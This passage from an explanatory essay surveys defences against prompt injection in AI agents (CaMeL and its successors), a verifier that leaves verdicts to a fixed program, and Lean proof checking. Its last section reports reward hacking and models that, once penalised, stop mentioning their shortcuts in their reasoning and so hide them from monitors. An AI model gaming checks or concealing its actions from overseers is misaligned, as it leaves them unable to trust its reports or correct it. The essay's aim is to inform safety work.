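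The interpreter applies exact rules, as Ethereum's nodes do. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a mathematical model of such agents and proves that changing data labelled untrusted can't affect any trusted value. But the interpreter checks only where data came from and where it may go. If the planning model confuses two contacts called Bob, the reminder goes to the wrong one because sending it doesn't break any rule.

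Someone also has to write and update the rules. Willison worries that users who are asked for approval too often will start saying yes to everything, and the figures from Claude Code suggest he is right.

### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

A planner that can't read the email also can't adapt its plan to it. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever the manager's latest email says, the planner can't write the steps in advance.

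Researchers usually use AgentDojo to measure how much a defense reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks. It contains 97 everyday tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat, and researchers can add attacks to them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and did about as well on the tasks as an unprotected agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that it completed 67% of the tasks.

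A later test was less favourable to CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo, where it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The SecureClaw system completed 59 but let a few attacks through. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their own setup, which may account for part of the difference.

Several systems from 2026 extend CaMeL or pursue the same goal with less overhead. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for everything that might appear there, such as a cookie banner or a program that is already open. Its plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks.

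The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent and kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when allowed five attempts at each task. Of 109 tasks the unprotected agent had solved, the protected one solved 31 on its first attempt and 62 within five. Text on the screen can still affect which of the planned branches the program follows, though it can't add a step to the plan.

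In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which one agent gives work to others. They found that protecting each agent separately doesn't fully protect the team. Their version of CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels whenever one agent passes work to another.

*APPA* (2026) lets an agent recover after the system blocks a step, whereas earlier defences stopped at that point. *Flowsh* (2026) tracks where data comes from in a command-line shell and asks for approval only when an action might leak or overwrite something protected.

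| System | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as rerun by *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 tasks |
| CaMeL on every agent in a team, Peters-Gill and colleagues | 0.2%, against 12.9% without it | 21.6 points below unprotected agents |
| Multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues | 0.0% | A further 3.2 points lower |
| *APPA* | 0 in 1,320 trials | 64% to 91%, across three models |
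| *Flowsh* | 0% | Highest among the tested defences that stopped every attack |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The attack rates from Peters-Gill and colleagues also come from a different set of tasks than the usefulness figures beside them.

CaMeL lowers scores less for stronger models. For the two strongest that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, putting CaMeL on every agent lowered scores by 13.4 points, compared with an average of 21.6. But even without CaMeL, only 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5, compared with 36% against the older GPT-4.1. The case for using CaMeL with the newest models therefore depends on attackers who adapt to their target, which the attacks in this test didn't do. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large study in which adaptive attacks had some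 success against every leading model.

Because CaMeL's plan is a program, other software can examine it before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team whose policy requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. Under CaMeL, an agent might spend a long time analysing an alert before the interpreter rejects the last step for lack of approval.

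CaMeLoT turns the plan into a map of every route through the program. A model checker, a tool that searches such maps exhaustively, looks for a route that disconnects a computer without approval. If it finds one, it sends that route back to the planning model, which can add the missing step. In the map, a loop can repeat any number of times, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### Verdicts from a fixed program

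CaMeL's rules govern how data moves, but a company usually also wants to know whether an agent did the task properly, and no fixed rule can settle that for every task. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen et al., November 2026) uses language models to work out what to check, but leaves the verdict to an ordinary program.

The verifier starts with an agent's finished work and a record of how the agent did it:

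1. One model breaks the agent's account of the work into separate claims.
2. Another lists the conditions that would have to hold. For the final result, it reads only the original task and some basic facts about the starting point. It never sees the agent's account, so the agent can't lower the standard by redefining the goal.
3. A critic looks for conditions that are missing or too strict.
4. For each condition, one model proposes a test, another runs it, and a third reviews the evidence.
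5. The fixed program combines the results into one of five verdicts, which are verified, supported, partial, unverified and refuted.

None of the models can award a pass. A test that crashes never counts in the agent's favour, and the final result can't pass on the agent's record alone, because at least one test must examine the result itself.

In the earlier billing example, the task might be to correct a rounding error without changing anyone's permissions. Even if the agent's summary mentioned only the rounding, the second model would still list the permissions condition, because it is in the task. The verdict would be "refuted" if a test showed that an ordinary user could now issue refunds, and "unverified" if the test crashed.

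Sun and colleagues first used the verifier to choose among five recorded attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. The choice mattered for only 36 tasks, because on the others all five attempts had succeeded or all five had failed. The verifier picked a correct attempt for 30 of the 36. The same model picked correctly for 24 when it only scored the records, and the best published version of that scoring method, which used a different model, did so for about 28.

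These numbers may slightly overstate the verifier's performance. The study counted a tie for first place as a success if any of the tied attempts was correct, and a handful of possible verdicts will produce more ties than a fine-grained score.

In a second experiment, an agent could consult the verifier while it worked:

| Test | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
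| Hard mathematics problems | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Command-line tasks | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| Reproducing known software flaws | 50 | 37 | 45 |

Across the three tests, the agent solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and nine only without it. If the verifier made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in a thousand. But with the verifier, the agent also took roughly ten times as long, and on the first two tests the system sent it back to work if it tried to finish without a verdict. The study didn't test an agent that got the same extra time without the verifier, so the verifier's advice may not explain the whole gain.

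Checking a recorded attempt also took longer than producing it, tens of minutes compared with about three. On Ethereum, by contrast, checking a block takes less work than building one.

The slow check found problems that faster ones missed. In one task, an agent wrote a program to do a calculation on tables of numbers, and the program got full marks on the benchmark's own tests. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one for which the answer broke a condition stated in the task. It saved that input, so anyone can repeat the test. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent earned the marks without really doing the task. It could equally be an ordinary rounding bug, although one of the agent's own tests had failed before the agent submitted the program.

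The verifier chose wrongly on six tasks. On two, it approved a faulty attempt because its tests relied on files that the agent had changed, so the generator had influenced the check without giving any explanation. On another two, it rejected the only correct attempt because it read one clause of the task too literally. A stronger model corrected some of the verifier's other errors but repeated both of these kinds of error. The fixed program stops the models from approving work without checking it, but it can't add a condition that none of them thought of.

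### Proofs that a small program can check

Mathematicians can check a proof without using AI models if they write both the claim and its proof in a formal language, such as the widely used Lean. A person or an AI system writes the proof, and Lean's tools expand it into elementary steps. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, then tests every step against fixed rules of logic.

To prove that the square of every even number is even, an AI system could write an even number n as 2k for some whole number k, so that n² = 4k² = 2(2k²), which is again twice a whole number. The kernel confirms that each equality follows from the rules of arithmetic and that the last expression fits the definition of "even". If the system wrote 2(k²) instead of 2(2k²), the kernel would reject the proof, however well the system explained it.

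Only the kernel has to be correct, because a mistake by the AI system or in the tools that expand the proof normally just produces a proof that the kernel rejects. Programmers have also written independent versions of the kernel, so a second program can repeat the check, much as Ethereum's validators run software from several teams.

In a recent example, OpenAI's AI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in the theory of computing. The New York Times reported the work, released on 26 October 2026, in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. Faster methods than trying them all were already known,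 but the hypothesis was that the time needed in the worst cases still grows exponentially. Formally, this means that for some constant δ > 0, no method solves every such problem in time 2^(δn).

Refuting the hypothesis requires a proof that no such constant exists. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), OpenAI's refutation came with a proof that Lean had checked, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), where o(n) is an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

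Many results showing that other problems are hard relied on the hypothesis or a stronger version of it, and Fortnow explains that they lose this support. Because so many results are affected, it helps that readers can run the kernel on a Lean proof without trusting the company or the AI system behind it. Running the kernel is closer to the way Ethereum's nodes re-execute a block than auto mode, CaMeL or Agent-as-a-Verifier is. Both checks apply rules fixed in advance, regardless of who produced the work. Checking a proof is also far easier than producing one, since the kernel only follows the steps and doesn't have to search for them.

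People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. For 3-SAT, they need to confirm that the Lean definition covers every 3-SAT puzzle, that n is the number of variables, and that the definition of running time counts every elementary step. If that definition counted trying all 2ⁿ choices as a single step, a proof that 3-SAT is easy would be valid but wouldn't show that a real computer could solve it quickly.

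Formal definitions can also differ from everyday ones. In Lean, dividing a number by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 if both are natural numbers. Mathematicians who work with Lean know these conventions, but a newcomer could easily misread a statement that depends on them. The statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so reading them carefully is manageable. Lean can also list the axioms a proof uses, so readers can see whether it assumes anything unusual.

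The same limit would apply to an AI agent's ordinary work. In the earlier database example, a company could require the agent to prove that its command deletes only accounts that closed more than seven years ago. The kernel would reject any proof for the faulty command, which selected accounts by their last login. But if somebody had written the requirement in terms of logins, the kernel would accept the proof, and the company would lose the records of 300 paying customers. The proof would also need an accurate formal description of how the database behaves. For some goals, such as writing a reply that a customer finds helpful, nobody knows how to write the formal statement.

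### When training reaches the evidence

Training can change what a model writes about its own work, though not what the kernel accepts. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. The reasoning is useful evidence only as long as the model keeps mentioning what it does.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that accidentally damaged this evidence. The developers penalised a model for taking shortcuts that earned the reward without properly doing the task. They meant the penalty to apply to the model's answers, but it also affected the written reasoning.

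*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11 of them in its reasoning. If the total grew in line with the signs of shortcuts in its solutions, it would have taken 126 by the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Someone reading only the reasoning would have seen less talk of shortcuts and might have thought the penalty was working, even though the number of hidden shortcuts had quadrupled.

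This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. In a similar run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the change. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Other developers have made the same mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that the mistake affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and was at least Anthropic's second such accident. (CoT is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) Redwood adds that Anthropic didn't rely much on reading this reasoning when it argued that the model was safe, and that OpenAI appears to have avoided the problem.

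Keeping the penalty away from the reasoning may not be enough. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments that penalised a model only when its final answer mentioned a certain kind of cheating. The model stopped mentioning it in its reasoning too.

Ethereum has no equivalent. Builders also learn which blocks win auctions, but every node runs the whole payload, and nothing a builder learns changes the result. An AI model's reasoning is evidence written by the model itself. A hash wouldn't make it reliable, because the model could commit to its reasoning in advance and still leave out the shortcut.

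Auto mode avoids this problem because its classifier never reads the agent's reasoning. Anthropic points out that the classifier can stop a harmful action even if the agent has concealed its purpose, while a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch bad intentions behind an action that looks harmless. But training could weaken the classifier if developers rewarded the agent for getting actions past it.

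A developer could keep one checker out of training and use it only to decide whether a model is fit for release. But if the developer responds to each rejection by training another model until one passes, this still selects for models that satisfy the checker, including any whose faults it can't detect.
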